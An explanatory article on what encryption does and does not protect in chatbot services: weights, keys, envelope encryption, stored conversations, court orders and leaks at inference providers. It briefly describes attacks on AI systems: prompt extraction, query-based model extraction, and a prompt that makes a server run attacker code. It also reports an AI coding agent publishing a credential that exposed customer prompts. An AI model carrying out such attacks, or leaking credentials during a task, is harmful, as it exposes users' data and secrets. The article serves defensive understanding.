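# Encrypting chatbot code, model weights and user data: what it protects and what it does not

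## What is there to protect in a chatbot, and what can encryption do?

A chatbot is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and their competitors all use large language models, which consist of weights and code. The weights are a very long list of numbers that a company produced by training on text, and the code uses them to work out the next piece of an answer. The company usually keeps the weights on its own or rented servers, and people use the model through an app or a website. To stop outsiders from reading or copying the weights, code and conversations, these companies rely heavily on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it.

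How well encryption works depends on where the data is during the attack and who the attacker is. It hinders someone who steals a disk from a data centre much more than an engineer with a valid login. It does not stop a customer from copying the model's behaviour by asking it questions.

### From the phone to the model and back

Suppose an employee types "How much parental leave do I get?" into a company's assistant on a phone. *Threat-Based Analysis and Management of Security Risks in AI Chatbot Systems* (Oras, 2025), a review of twelve papers, divides a simple chatbot into a user interface, a back-end that moves and processes data, and a component that holds the model. The employee sees only the interface, which here is the phone app. Little in the app's code is secret, since anyone can download it and take it apart, but the app also stores a login token. Someone who copies that token may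 be able to open the employee's past conversations.

The question travels over the internet to a data centre, where it often passes through a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming traffic among servers. In many services, the load balancer also removes the encryption that protected the question on its way. In *Private Cloud Compute*, a description of its own system for running models on servers, Apple (2024) warns that such a machine may log thousands of requests during a troubleshooting session.

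The serving code then checks the account, fetches the earlier messages and assembles the text that the model will process. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains hidden instructions from the operator, perhaps to be brief and to quote the staff handbook. Many chatbots also search an index of documents, in this case the handbook. The index stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the code can find passages close in meaning to the question and add them to the text. If a firm has indexed its contracts or personnel files, the index may be worth more to a thief than any single conversation.

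All of this reaches the model as one continuous text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) attributes many weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. Among the attacks it lists is prompt extraction, in which a user tries to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt.

The serving code then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a reply one token at a time. Each token takes a huge number of multiplications and additions with the weights, which sit in the memory of specialised processors. The software may check the reply for errors or forbidden content before sending it back to the phone. It normally saves a copy of the question and answer in a database so that the employee can reopen the conversation the next day.

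The weights are the most expensive item on this route. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, and computing power to run the model. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights fill a terabyte, and a terabyte leaving a network is easier to notice than a short file. The architecture is harder to contain because an engineer can memorise it. In a later study, RAND treats "algorithmic insights", the know-how behind a model, as a separate asset and judges them harder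 to protect than weights because they are so widely distributed.

The smallest items are the encryption keys. A typical key is 32 bytes long, and anyone with the right keys can read everything else the company has encrypted.

### Plaintext, ciphertext and keys

Plaintext is data in readable form. A cipher is a procedure that combines plaintext with a key, a short secret number, to produce ciphertext. Ciphertext looks random and, according to the security company Rapid7's summary of NIST's definition, reveals nothing about the original content. The procedure is public, and only the key has to stay secret.

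A symmetric cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The standard example is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. OpenAI states in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* that it encrypts stored business data with AES-256, which uses a 256-bit key. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, about 10⁷⁷, so nobody will find the right one by trying them all. An attacker has to look for a flaw in the cipher or get hold of the key.

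AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. It puts each block through repeated rounds of substitution and mixing (14 rounds in AES-256), and every round uses material from the key. In one common arrangement, AES encrypts a running counter to produce a stream of random-looking bits. The software then combines that stream with the plaintext using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, the letter "h" is stored as 01101000. If the stream at that point is 10110011, the ciphertext is 11011011. Applying XOR with the same stream again restores 01101000, and only someone with the key can regenerate the stream.

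Public-key cryptography lets a phone and a server that have never communicated before agree on a key, even if someone is listening. In the Diffie–Hellman method, both start from two public numbers, such as 23 and 5. The phone picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8. The server picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵ divided by 23, which is 19. The phone then raises 19 to the power 6, the server raises 8 to the power 15, and each divides the result by 23 to get the same remainder, 2, which is their shared key. A listener sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 but neither secret number. Anyone could work out the secrets when the numbers are this small. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or a related method based on elliptic curves, and their safety depends on the secrets being impractical to work out.

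TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, uses an exchange of this kind and then switches to a symmetric cipher such as AES, which is much faster. A certificate lets the phone check that it is connected to the right company's server. Apple's system adds a second layer. The phone encrypts the request with a new key, then encrypts that key with the public keys of particular servers. Each of those servers holds a matching private key that can decrypt the new key, while a load balancer in between can pass the request on but cannot read it.

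Encryption replaces a large secret with a small one. A company that encrypts a terabyte of weights no longer has to stop others from getting the encrypted file, but it has to keep the 32-byte key secret, and it has to bring the key and the weights together whenever it runs the model.

### At rest, in transit and in use

Data is at rest when it is stored on a disk or in a backup, in transit when it moves across a network, and in use when a processor is working on it. Cloud systems usually encrypt data in storage and on the network but decrypt it for processing, according to *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft NIST report on AI in the cloud (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026). OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* states that model weight files also "must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used".

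The reason is that arithmetic on numbers encrypted with an ordinary cipher gives wrong answers. Suppose a model has to multiply a weight of 6 by an input of 7, which should give 42. In binary, 6 is 0110, and encrypting it by XOR with the key 1011 gives 1101, which is 13. The processor multiplies 13 by 7 and gets 91, and decrypting that with the same key gives 80 instead of 42. A good ordinary cipher destroys the relations between numbers that calculation depends on. Cryptographers have designed special schemes that allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but they make it much slower.

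A chatbot's server has to process the user's message to answer it, just as it has to process the weights. A messaging service only delivers messages, so it can carry text that it cannot read. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told Wired, in an interview quoted by MacStories, that the data "had to at some level be readable by the server". Apple therefore ruled out complete end-to-end encryption, in which only the people at the two ends of a conversation can read it. Google Cloud's *Confidential Computing*, however, uses "end-to-end encryption" to mean the combination of encryption at rest, in transit and in use. A service can meet that description while its server works on the user's words in plaintext.

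What companies sell as encryption in use is mostly a hardware technique that relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a part of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its administrators' software, cannot read. Data stays encrypted in the computer's main memory and becomes plaintext only inside the TEE, where it is harder to reach. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's operator then sees neither the prompt nor the answer. The paper attaches important provisos, including that designers built TEEs mainly to withstand software attacks.

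### Two meanings of "model extraction"

"Extracting a model" can mean two different things. One is weight theft, in which an attacker gets into a network, a backup or a device and copies the files. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, puts this under *Exfiltration*, the theft of AI artifacts or other information about an AI system.

The other is query-based extraction, in which the attacker never accesses the files. In MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, the adversary sends many queries and trains a separate model on the answers until it behaves like the original. NIST's definition of model extraction focuses instead on learning the architecture and parameters through queries. Query-based extraction can therefore aim to recover some of the actual parameters or to build an imitation.

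Owners have some reason to treat all this as one problem. MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* points out that a thief who succeeds by either route can use the service without limit or payment. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights also groups model extraction and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) with wiretaps, bribery and guessed passwords.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights and restricting access to them, and lists "Model Extraction" among the threats that this mitigates. That is right if extraction means copying the weights file, but wrong if the attacker extracts the model by querying it. The queries go to a running model whose weights the server has already decrypted, and the answers come back over an encrypted connection to the attacker's own computer, which has the key.

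### Six attackers

RAND ranks attackers by their resources on five levels, the highest being the best-funded state operations. It is more useful to judge encryption by where an attacker is and whether they can reach plaintext or a usable key from there. Six positions cover most cases.

Storage and network encryption work best against disk thieves and eavesdroppers, because neither has the key. A disk thief takes a drive, a backup tape or a discarded server. An eavesdropper taps a cable or runs the Wi-Fi network in a café, and can still see how long each message is and when it was sent.

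An intruder with stolen credentials logs in as an employee or as one of the company's own programs. Storage systems commonly decrypt files for any account with the right permission, so the intruder may not need the encryption key to read them. Apple notes that ransomware gangs routinely go after administrators' credentials to get this kind of access.

An insider or cloud operator does not need to steal a login. OpenAI's *Security Measures* limit credentials for its service environment to employees whose job involves supporting the service, so a small group still has access. Anthropic encrypts consumer conversations in transit and at rest, but allows designated staff to review them when enforcing its usage policy.

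Some models run on a phone, a laptop or a customer's own server. The device's owner then has the encrypted weights, and the device must be able to decrypt them to run the model.

A paying user has only an account, which lets them send queries to a trained model and receive what it generates. NIST calls this query access.

The table below shows whether encryption in a given state keeps the weights or other people's conversations from each of the six attackers. It assumes that the encryption works as designed and that no other defence helps.

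| Attacker | At rest | In transit | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of a disk | Yes | No | No |
| Eavesdropper | No | Yes | No |
| Intruder with stolen credentials | Partly | No | Partly |
| Insider or cloud operator | Partly | No | Partly |
| Owner of the device | No | No | Partly |
| Paying user | No | No | No |

The "partly" entries under "at rest" depend on who may use the key. An account that can open the storage but cannot use the key gets only ciphertext, as does a cloud company whose customer keeps the key elsewhere. Under "in use", the entries depend on the TEE, which blocks ordinary administrators but protects less against someone who can change the approved software or open the hardware.

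Attackers can also move from one row to another. One route in RAND's catalogue is a prompt that makes the server run the attacker's code. A paying user who does this becomes an intruder on the machine where the weights are already decrypted.

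## What does encrypting stored files achieve, and who holds the keys?

A server needs the key to its encrypted weights every time it starts. If the company saves the key on the same disk as the weights, a thief who takes the disk gets both. If an engineer has to type the key in, the server cannot restart until one is available. Cloud companies avoid both problems with envelope encryption, in which they encrypt the key with a second key and keep that second key in a separate service that does not release it.

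### A key for the file and a key for the key

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google run key management services of this kind. AWS's *GenerateDataKey* describes a procedure in which a company first creates a master key inside the service. The company's software then requests a data key. The service generates a random key, 32 bytes for AES-256, and returns two copies, one in plaintext and one encrypted ("wrapped") with the master key. The software encrypts the weights with the plaintext copy, erases that copy from memory and saves the wrapped copy next to the encrypted weights. Nobody has to hide the wrapped copy, because it is useless without the master key.

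When a chatbot server starts, it reads the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key from storage. It sends the wrapped key to the key service, using its own account. The service checks whether that account has permission to use the master key and, if so, unwraps the data key and returns it. The server then decrypts the weights into memory. The weights never pass through the key service, and they would be too large for it because Google's accepts at most 64 KiB per request and AWS's 4 KB.

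Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the same method, except that the customer's own software generates the data key and Google's service only wraps it. The master key never leaves Google's service, and AWS's *Generate data keys* says customers cannot download the master keys they create there. A company can also keep the master key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does the wrapping and unwrapping internally. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service overview* suggests software keys for the least sensitive data and hardware or external keys for the most sensitive.

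One master key can encrypt many data keys, so a company can restrict and record decryption in one place. But AWS does not store or track data keys after handing them over. If a server leaks its data key an hour after start-up, the log shows only an ordinary request from a permitted account. AWS can reduce this risk by releasing the data key only to a machine whose hardware has proved which software it runs.

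### A 140 GB model under a 32-byte key

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. One processor core decrypting 2 GB per second would need 70 seconds, and eight would need about nine. That speed is a cautious assumption, since Biggers (2025), a developer of encryption code for Linux, measured 35.2 GB per second on a single thread of a recent AMD server processor, which would decrypt the model in four seconds. That test used a disk-encryption mode of AES that does less work per byte than the one discussed next. Even so, reading 140 GB from storage will often take longer than decrypting it.

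The usual choice for files is AES-GCM. It combines the counter method described earlier with a tag, a short checksum that depends on the key. If someone has altered the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), the NIST standard for GCM, limits each message to about 64 gigabytes.

The limit comes from the size of the counter. For each message, AES-GCM joins a starting value called the initialization vector (IV), usually 96 bits long, to a 32-bit counter that rises by one for every 16-byte block. Data blocks can use all 2³² counter values except 0, which stays unused, and 1, which goes into the tag. One message can therefore hold (2³² − 2) × 16 = 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, just under 64 GiB (68.7 GB). Two such messages hold 137.4 GB, so the 140 GB model needs at least three.

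If the counter ran past its limit, it would return to values it had already used and produce the same stream of bits again. In the earlier example, the stream 10110011 turned the letter "h", 01101000, into 11011011. The same stream would turn "i", 01101001, into 11011010. A thief can XOR the two ciphertexts without knowing the key. The stream cancels out and leaves 00000001, which is also the XOR of the two letters, so a thief who can guess one letter can work out the other. The same happens if software uses an IV twice with one key, and Dworkin warns that this "may compromise the security assurance almost entirely".

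In practice, software splits files into much smaller pieces than the limit requires. AWS's encryption library for customers splits data into 4 KB frames by default, so the model would become about 34 million frames, each with its own IV and tag. Each frame also has a sequence number, and AWS specifies that the library stops with an error if a frame is out of order, so an attacker cannot rearrange them unnoticed. The 32 extra bytes per frame add about 1.1 GB to the file. Splitting may eventually become unnecessary, because NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version of GCM with a 64-bit counter, which could encrypt any model as one message.

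Encryption reduces the secret from 140 GB to a 32-byte key, which helps a thief as well as the owner. Network monitoring is very unlikely to detect the theft of something that small. The thief can copy the ciphertext from the least protected backup and steal the key from somewhere else months later. Because the company stores the data key only in wrapped form, a thief who controls an account with permission to use the master key may not need to steal any key at all.

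### Customer-managed keys and revocation

By default, the cloud company creates and manages the master key for the customer. With a customer-managed key, the customer creates the master key in the provider's service, decides which accounts may use it and can disable it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes a stricter option, in which the key is stored in a key manager outside Google.

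Suppose a company imports its own model into Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models. Bedrock has to decrypt the weights to run them, so the company gives it a grant, a limited permission that covers decrypting the data key. If the company revokes the grant or changes the rules on the key, Bedrock can no longer access the model, according to AWS. The same applies to models a customer adapts within Bedrock. AWS stores the files for those models in a bucket it controls, and its *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* advises customers to encrypt the files with a key the customers manage themselves.

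A provider can still read data protected by a customer-managed key while it has the customer's permission to use that key, because its software can unwrap the data key whenever it needs to. The customer gains a say over who gets that permission and a way to end it. Some chatbot products offer a similar arrangement for stored conversations.

Revoking a key also does not always cut off access immediately. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes an encrypted disk attached to a running server. The server's hardware holds the unwrapped data key for as long as the disk stays attached. If the customer disables the master key, the server can still read from and write to the disk, but attaching the disk again after detaching it will fail. A chatbot server with its weights already in memory would likewise keep answering questions until it restarted.

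Revocation also cannot stop a thief who saved the data key from decrypting a stolen copy of the file, since that no longer requires the master key. The company can re-encrypt the weights under a new data key, but that protects only copies made afterward.

A customer can also delete a master key, but deletion is irreversible, so AWS's *Enable and disable keys* recommends disabling it first. Deletion can be useful because, if nobody has kept the data keys, it makes every file under that master key unreadable, including copies in backups the company has forgotten about.

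### CryptoTensors and the cost of loading an encrypted model

A model file is a collection of tensors, which are tables of numbers such as the weights of one layer. Loading software often reads only some of the tensors, for example when it spreads a model over several processors. It cannot do this if the owner has encrypted the whole file as one piece. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a way round this problem that builds on Safetensors, one of the most popular formats for publishing models.

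A Safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor. CryptoTensors leaves the header readable, encrypts each tensor under its own random key, and encrypts those keys with a master key. It stores the encrypted keys, initialization vectors and authentication tags in the header, so every tensor keeps its size and its place in the file. Encrypting all 707 tensors of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with about 32 billion weights, added 178 KB to a file of roughly 65 GB. Because the header stays readable, anyone who has the file can learn much of the model's architecture from the names and shapes of the tensors.

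Zhu and colleagues timed Qwen3-32B in Transformers and vLLM, two common programs for running models.

| Program | Loading, unencrypted | Loading, encrypted | Tokens per second, unencrypted | Tokens per second, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 21 s | 108 s | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| vLLM | 7.6 s | 112 s | 43.1 | 42.9 |

Loading takes far longer, but answers come at the same speed, because the model runs on decrypted weights either way. Decryption causes only a small part of the delay. Loading one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055, and the rest was spent copying data in memory and converting it for Python. At that rate, decryption would account for about 12 of the 87 extra seconds in Transformers, so a better-built version should load much faster. The comparison probably also overstates how much encryption slows loading, because the unencrypted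 file must already have been in memory. The test server kept its files on an ordinary hard disk, which cannot deliver 65 GB in 7.6 seconds. Reading the file from a slow disk would take minutes with or without encryption.

Owners can save time by encrypting only some tensors. In a test on a smaller model, Zhu and colleagues encrypted a randomly chosen tenth of the tensors, which added about 5% to the time needed to save the file. They measured time and memory but not how much of the model a thief could rebuild from the other nine tenths, so the result doesn't show whether partial encryption is safe.

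Unlike the cloud services, CryptoTensors sends the master key itself to the user's machine, after a key service checks the file's rules about who may open it. Someone who keeps that key can decrypt the whole file from then on, even if the rules later change. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the file but no keys, and their study does not cover how the key service is protected. Within those limits, the format makes a copied file useless by itself.

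### Encrypting code and signing it

Companies often distribute serving code as a container image, a package that holds a program together with everything it needs to run. They can encrypt the image just as they encrypt weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes putting the weights in the image as well. The owner encrypts and signs the package before publishing it, and it cannot run until the owner releases the key to a machine that has passed a hardware check. Red Hat, a large supplier of open-source software, describes this as work in development.

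Signing a program makes changes to it detectable but, unlike encrypting, leaves it readable. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file and processes it with a private key to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one bit of the program has changed. An AES-GCM tag also reveals changes, but anyone who can check the tag has the secret key and could make a new tag for an altered file. Because a public key cannot create signatures, a company can let millions of phones check its app without enabling any of them to sign an altered version.

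A valid signature shows where code came from but doesn't prove that the code is safe, though people easily assume it does. On 11 May 2026, attackers hijacked the release system of TanStack, a set of open-source libraries for building web applications, and published 84 malicious package versions within six minutes. VentureBeat (2026) reported that all of them carried valid signed records of origin because TanStack's own system had built them.

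Neither technique helps when a company publishes its code by accident. In March 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, with a file that gave access to 513,000 lines of readable source code, including system prompts. Anthropic said the cause was human error in packaging. Encrypting the stored copy would not have prevented this, because the release process needed the plaintext and was authorized to read it.

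### Which thefts storage encryption stops

A thief can't read a copied encrypted backup any more than a stolen encrypted disk, unless the backup also contains the data key in plaintext or a login that can unwrap the key. Encryption protects data almost completely against both kinds of theft, and the overhead worked out above is small, so there is little reason to go without it.

Encryption may not protect a storage bucket (a cloud folder) that an administrator has mistakenly made public, because a service that decrypts files automatically will send plaintext to anyone who requests them. A separate master key helps if the service checks that each reader is allowed to use the key, since strangers then get an error message. If the service uses its own standing permission to decrypt the data key, strangers still get the plaintext.

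Encryption at rest does not protect files from a person or program that has permission to decrypt them. On a working chatbot service, that includes the serving software, the administrators who restore backups and often the engineers who investigate faults. RAND advises keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices, in addition to the access limits mentioned earlier.

### DeepSeek's open database

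In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, the cloud-security company Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's machines anyone could reach from the internet. Within minutes, its researchers found a database they could query from a web page without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January onwards, with users' chats and secret API keys (the codes that programs use to log in) in plaintext. Outsiders also had full control over the database's contents and, depending on its settings, might have been able to read other files on the server, though Wiz did not try this. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database.

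This account comes from Wiz itself, which did not mention whether DeepSeek had encrypted the disks. Disk encryption would not have protected the chats, because a database on an encrypted disk decrypts each record before answering a query, and this one answered queries from anybody. The database needed a password or, better still, a network that blocked outsiders from reaching it.

Encrypting messages in the application, before they reached the database, could have limited the damage. Google's guide distinguishes this from encryption in the storage layer, underneath the database. If DeepSeek's chat software had encrypted each message with a key the database could not use, visitors would have found ciphertext in the log. But DeepSeek's engineers would also have had trouble searching the log, and companies keep such logs mainly to search them when something breaks.

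### Stolen credentials at OpenAI

The TanStack attack reached OpenAI within days. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), the malicious software infected two employees' devices and got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. It took what OpenAI calls "limited credential material" and no other code or information. After an earlier attack of the same type, OpenAI had begun to introduce settings that would have blocked the download, but the two devices did not have them yet.

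Encrypting the devices or the repositories could not have stopped this, because the malware ran on the employees' machines and used their access. A logged-in employee has already unlocked the laptop's disk, and a repository sends readable code to anyone with access.

The repositories also contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. An attacker with the matching private keys could have signed a fake ChatGPT app that computers would accept as genuine. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so. It replaced the certificates, arranged with platform providers to block new approvals under the old ones, and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. If the private keys had existed only inside a hardware module that signs on request, the malware might have obtained a few signatures while it was active, but it could not have copied the keys.

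OpenAI reported no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, which would include the weights. It had brought in an outside forensics firm, but the published findings are OpenAI's own. The attack still shows how a thief might get past the encryption on a weights file. VentureBeat reported that the malware searched infected machines for cloud login tokens, password vaults and the settings of AI programming tools. If one of those tokens belongs to an account that is allowed to use the master key, the thief can have the data key unwrapped just as the company's server can.

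The remedy is to cancel every stolen credential before someone uses it, which requires knowing what the thief took. Grafana Labs, a software company hit by the same attack, reports in its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* that it missed at least one of the credentials involved, though it believed at the time that it had replaced them all.

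## Who can still read a user's conversations?

As with stored weights, encryption does not protect stored conversations from employees who are allowed to decrypt them, or from intruders with those employees' logins. A court can also order the company to decrypt conversations and hand them over.

Many chatbots pass messages to an inference provider, a firm that runs models for others, so the company that holds the keys may be one the user has never heard of. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that a breach at one such provider, Fireworks AI, exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking app.

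### The court order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly because they believe ChatGPT's answers reproduce their articles. To look for such answers, they asked for a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the offer, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

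OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case, and said the publishers accepted that figure. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein still upheld the order for the whole sample on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

OpenAI had also argued that the order invaded its users' privacy. Stein replied that people had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of someone whose phone calls are secretly recorded. The law firm Pearl Cohen's summary, *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, lists three safeguards that satisfied the court: the sample was far smaller than the billions of stored logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and an existing order limited who could see the material. Removing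 names and addresses helps, but someone who described an unusual job and a rare illness in the same chat might still be recognisable. Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

OpenAI's encryption made no difference to any of this, because OpenAI has the keys. A provider without the keys could have handed over only ciphertext, and one that had deleted the chats would have had nothing to hand over. But courts can stop a company from deleting chats. In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have erased, including, for several months, chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, since it had never stored their conversations.

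### Four ways to limit who reads a stored chat

In October 2026, OpenAI introduced Locked Chats, which moves selected ChatGPT conversations out of the normal history and search. Opening them takes a four-digit PIN or, on some phones, a fingerprint or face scan. This helps against a colleague who borrows an unlocked laptop, but not against the attackers discussed so far. OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT* states that locking a chat creates neither end-to-end encryption nor a separate encrypted vault. OpenAI keeps locked chats for as long as any others and may still have to produce them in court. *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) points out that locking also doesn't affect whether OpenAI uses them for training.

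When a user resets a forgotten PIN, OpenAI permanently deletes every locked chat, and its support staff cannot restore them. Because losing the key to an encrypted file also makes its contents unrecoverable, users could easily get the wrong impression that the PIN encrypts their chats. A four-digit PIN would make a very weak encryption key anyway. It has only 10,000 possible values, so a thief with the ciphertext could try them all in under three hours even if each guess took a full second.

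Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company behind Proton Mail, encrypts saved chats so that even the company cannot read them. According to Proton's *Lumo*, only the user's device can decrypt them. A thief who stole the stored copies, or a court that demanded them from Proton, would get only ciphertext.

Proton's servers still have to read each question to answer it. They also need the earlier messages in a conversation, so when a user continues an old chat, the device has to decrypt it and send the relevant text again. While the servers process that text, the user depends on Proton's promise not to keep logs. Lumo's open-source code lets outsiders check how the app encrypts saved chats, but not whether Proton's servers are running the published code.

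Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store a user's conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company will not keep prompts or answers after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. The exception is images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

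Deleting everything makes some kinds of misuse hard to detect. A person might spread a dangerous project over many harmless-looking questions, or test a model's safeguards from several accounts. OpenAI's older checks for ZDR customers looked at each exchange on its own. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated software looks for patterns across related exchanges. The customer stores the conversations on its own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. If the software finds a problem, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. The customer can share the conversation with OpenAI to appeal.

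OpenAI's systems therefore handle plaintext twice, once when the model answers and again when the safety software reviews the stored conversations. OpenAI's staff do not have the customer's keys, but as with the customer-managed keys described earlier, a program with permission to use a key can decrypt the data. Customers have to trust that program and anyone who can change it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that works on this infrastructure, includes software updates, appeals and incident handling among the difficulties. In November, OpenAI also began testing Private Inference, which uses protected hardware to isolate data while the model runs.

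Anthropic announced a similar scheme for businesses (EFS) in September 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that conversations stay in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys. Automated monitoring sends alerts directly to the customer, so Anthropic's staff do not need to read anything. Anthropic does not charge for the scheme, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and traffic. Sending alerts to the customer works well when one of its employees is misusing the model, but is less reassuring if the customer itself is responsible.

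| Arrangement | Who handles plaintext during an answer | Who can read the stored copy | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked Chats | User and OpenAI's servers | User and OpenAI | The same as for other chats |
| Lumo | User and Proton's servers | User only | No saved chats |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer and OpenAI's servers | Customer and automated safety software | Alert category and severity, and flagged images |
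| Anthropic's EFS | Customer and Anthropic's servers | Customer and automated monitoring | No routine access to chats |

The last three arrangements would greatly reduce what a thief could find in the provider's storage. But without protected hardware, an attacker already on the servers that produce the answers can copy a prompt as it arrives, even if the provider doesn't plan to store it.

### How Dragos caught providers leaking prompts

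Customers cannot normally see whether a provider keeps its promise about data retention. The security company Dragos tested this by planting secrets in prompts and waiting for someone to use them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the experiment, which used about two million prompts, uncovered three breached providers and several cases in which companies ignored retention settings.

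The team sent the prompts to popular AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained a password, a link to a private code repository, a unique web address or a working access key to an empty AWS account. Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that each secret appeared in only one prompt, sent to only one provider. Dragos also controlled whatever the secret gave access to. If someone tried an AWS key three days later, the researchers could find the exact prompt that had contained it, along with the model, the route and the privacy setting.

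That still might not identify the company responsible, because a request can pass through several companies on its way to a model. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes how Dragos traced the route. Each request included the address of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address and the time. The researchers also sent slightly faulty requests. Each company on the route wrapped the next company's error message in its own, so the layers showed the order of the companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found a system it could not identify on several hundred of them.

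The evidence is strongest where someone tried to log in with a planted key, since there was no legitimate reason for a program to do that. A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence because security software often opens links automatically. The method also misses any thief who reads prompts without using the planted secrets, so there may have been more breaches than the three Dragos found.

The earliest of the three breaches at OpenRouter providers began in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that none of the providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them, and that the attackers almost certainly took real customers' prompts too. In the largest breach, someone stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred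 AWS keys. The thief tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to create new users to keep access.

Some of those keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model. Dragos concluded that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived, though no provider has confirmed this. Network encryption often ends there. If Dragos is right, the thief had the prompts before the provider's software could act on any instruction about storing them.

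In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote, as quoted in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). One attacker seems to have broken into two of the three providers, because someone working from a single rented server used secrets that had been sent to both.

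Dragos did not name the three. On 21 November, two days after Dragos published its findings, the inference provider Together AI disclosed a leak of its own in *Security event* (2026). The company had collected samples of customers' prompts for testing and kept them in a private online repository. Faisal (2026) reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent then put a credential for that repository into public code, and an outsider used it to download the samples. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

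Dragos also found leaks that did not involve a break-in. On one marketplace, which sends requests to the reseller with the lowest price, resellers turned on logging and collected customers' prompts. One reseller, apparently using a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. Another company had been forwarding some of its customers' prompts to the marketplace without their knowledge. It told Dragos that it had stopped.

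A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". The result was the same for prompts sent to American companies that host the lab's models. Automatic link scanning might explain much of this, but it does not explain how someone could post one link's full address in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it. People in Beijing and Shanghai opened that link within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only its first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

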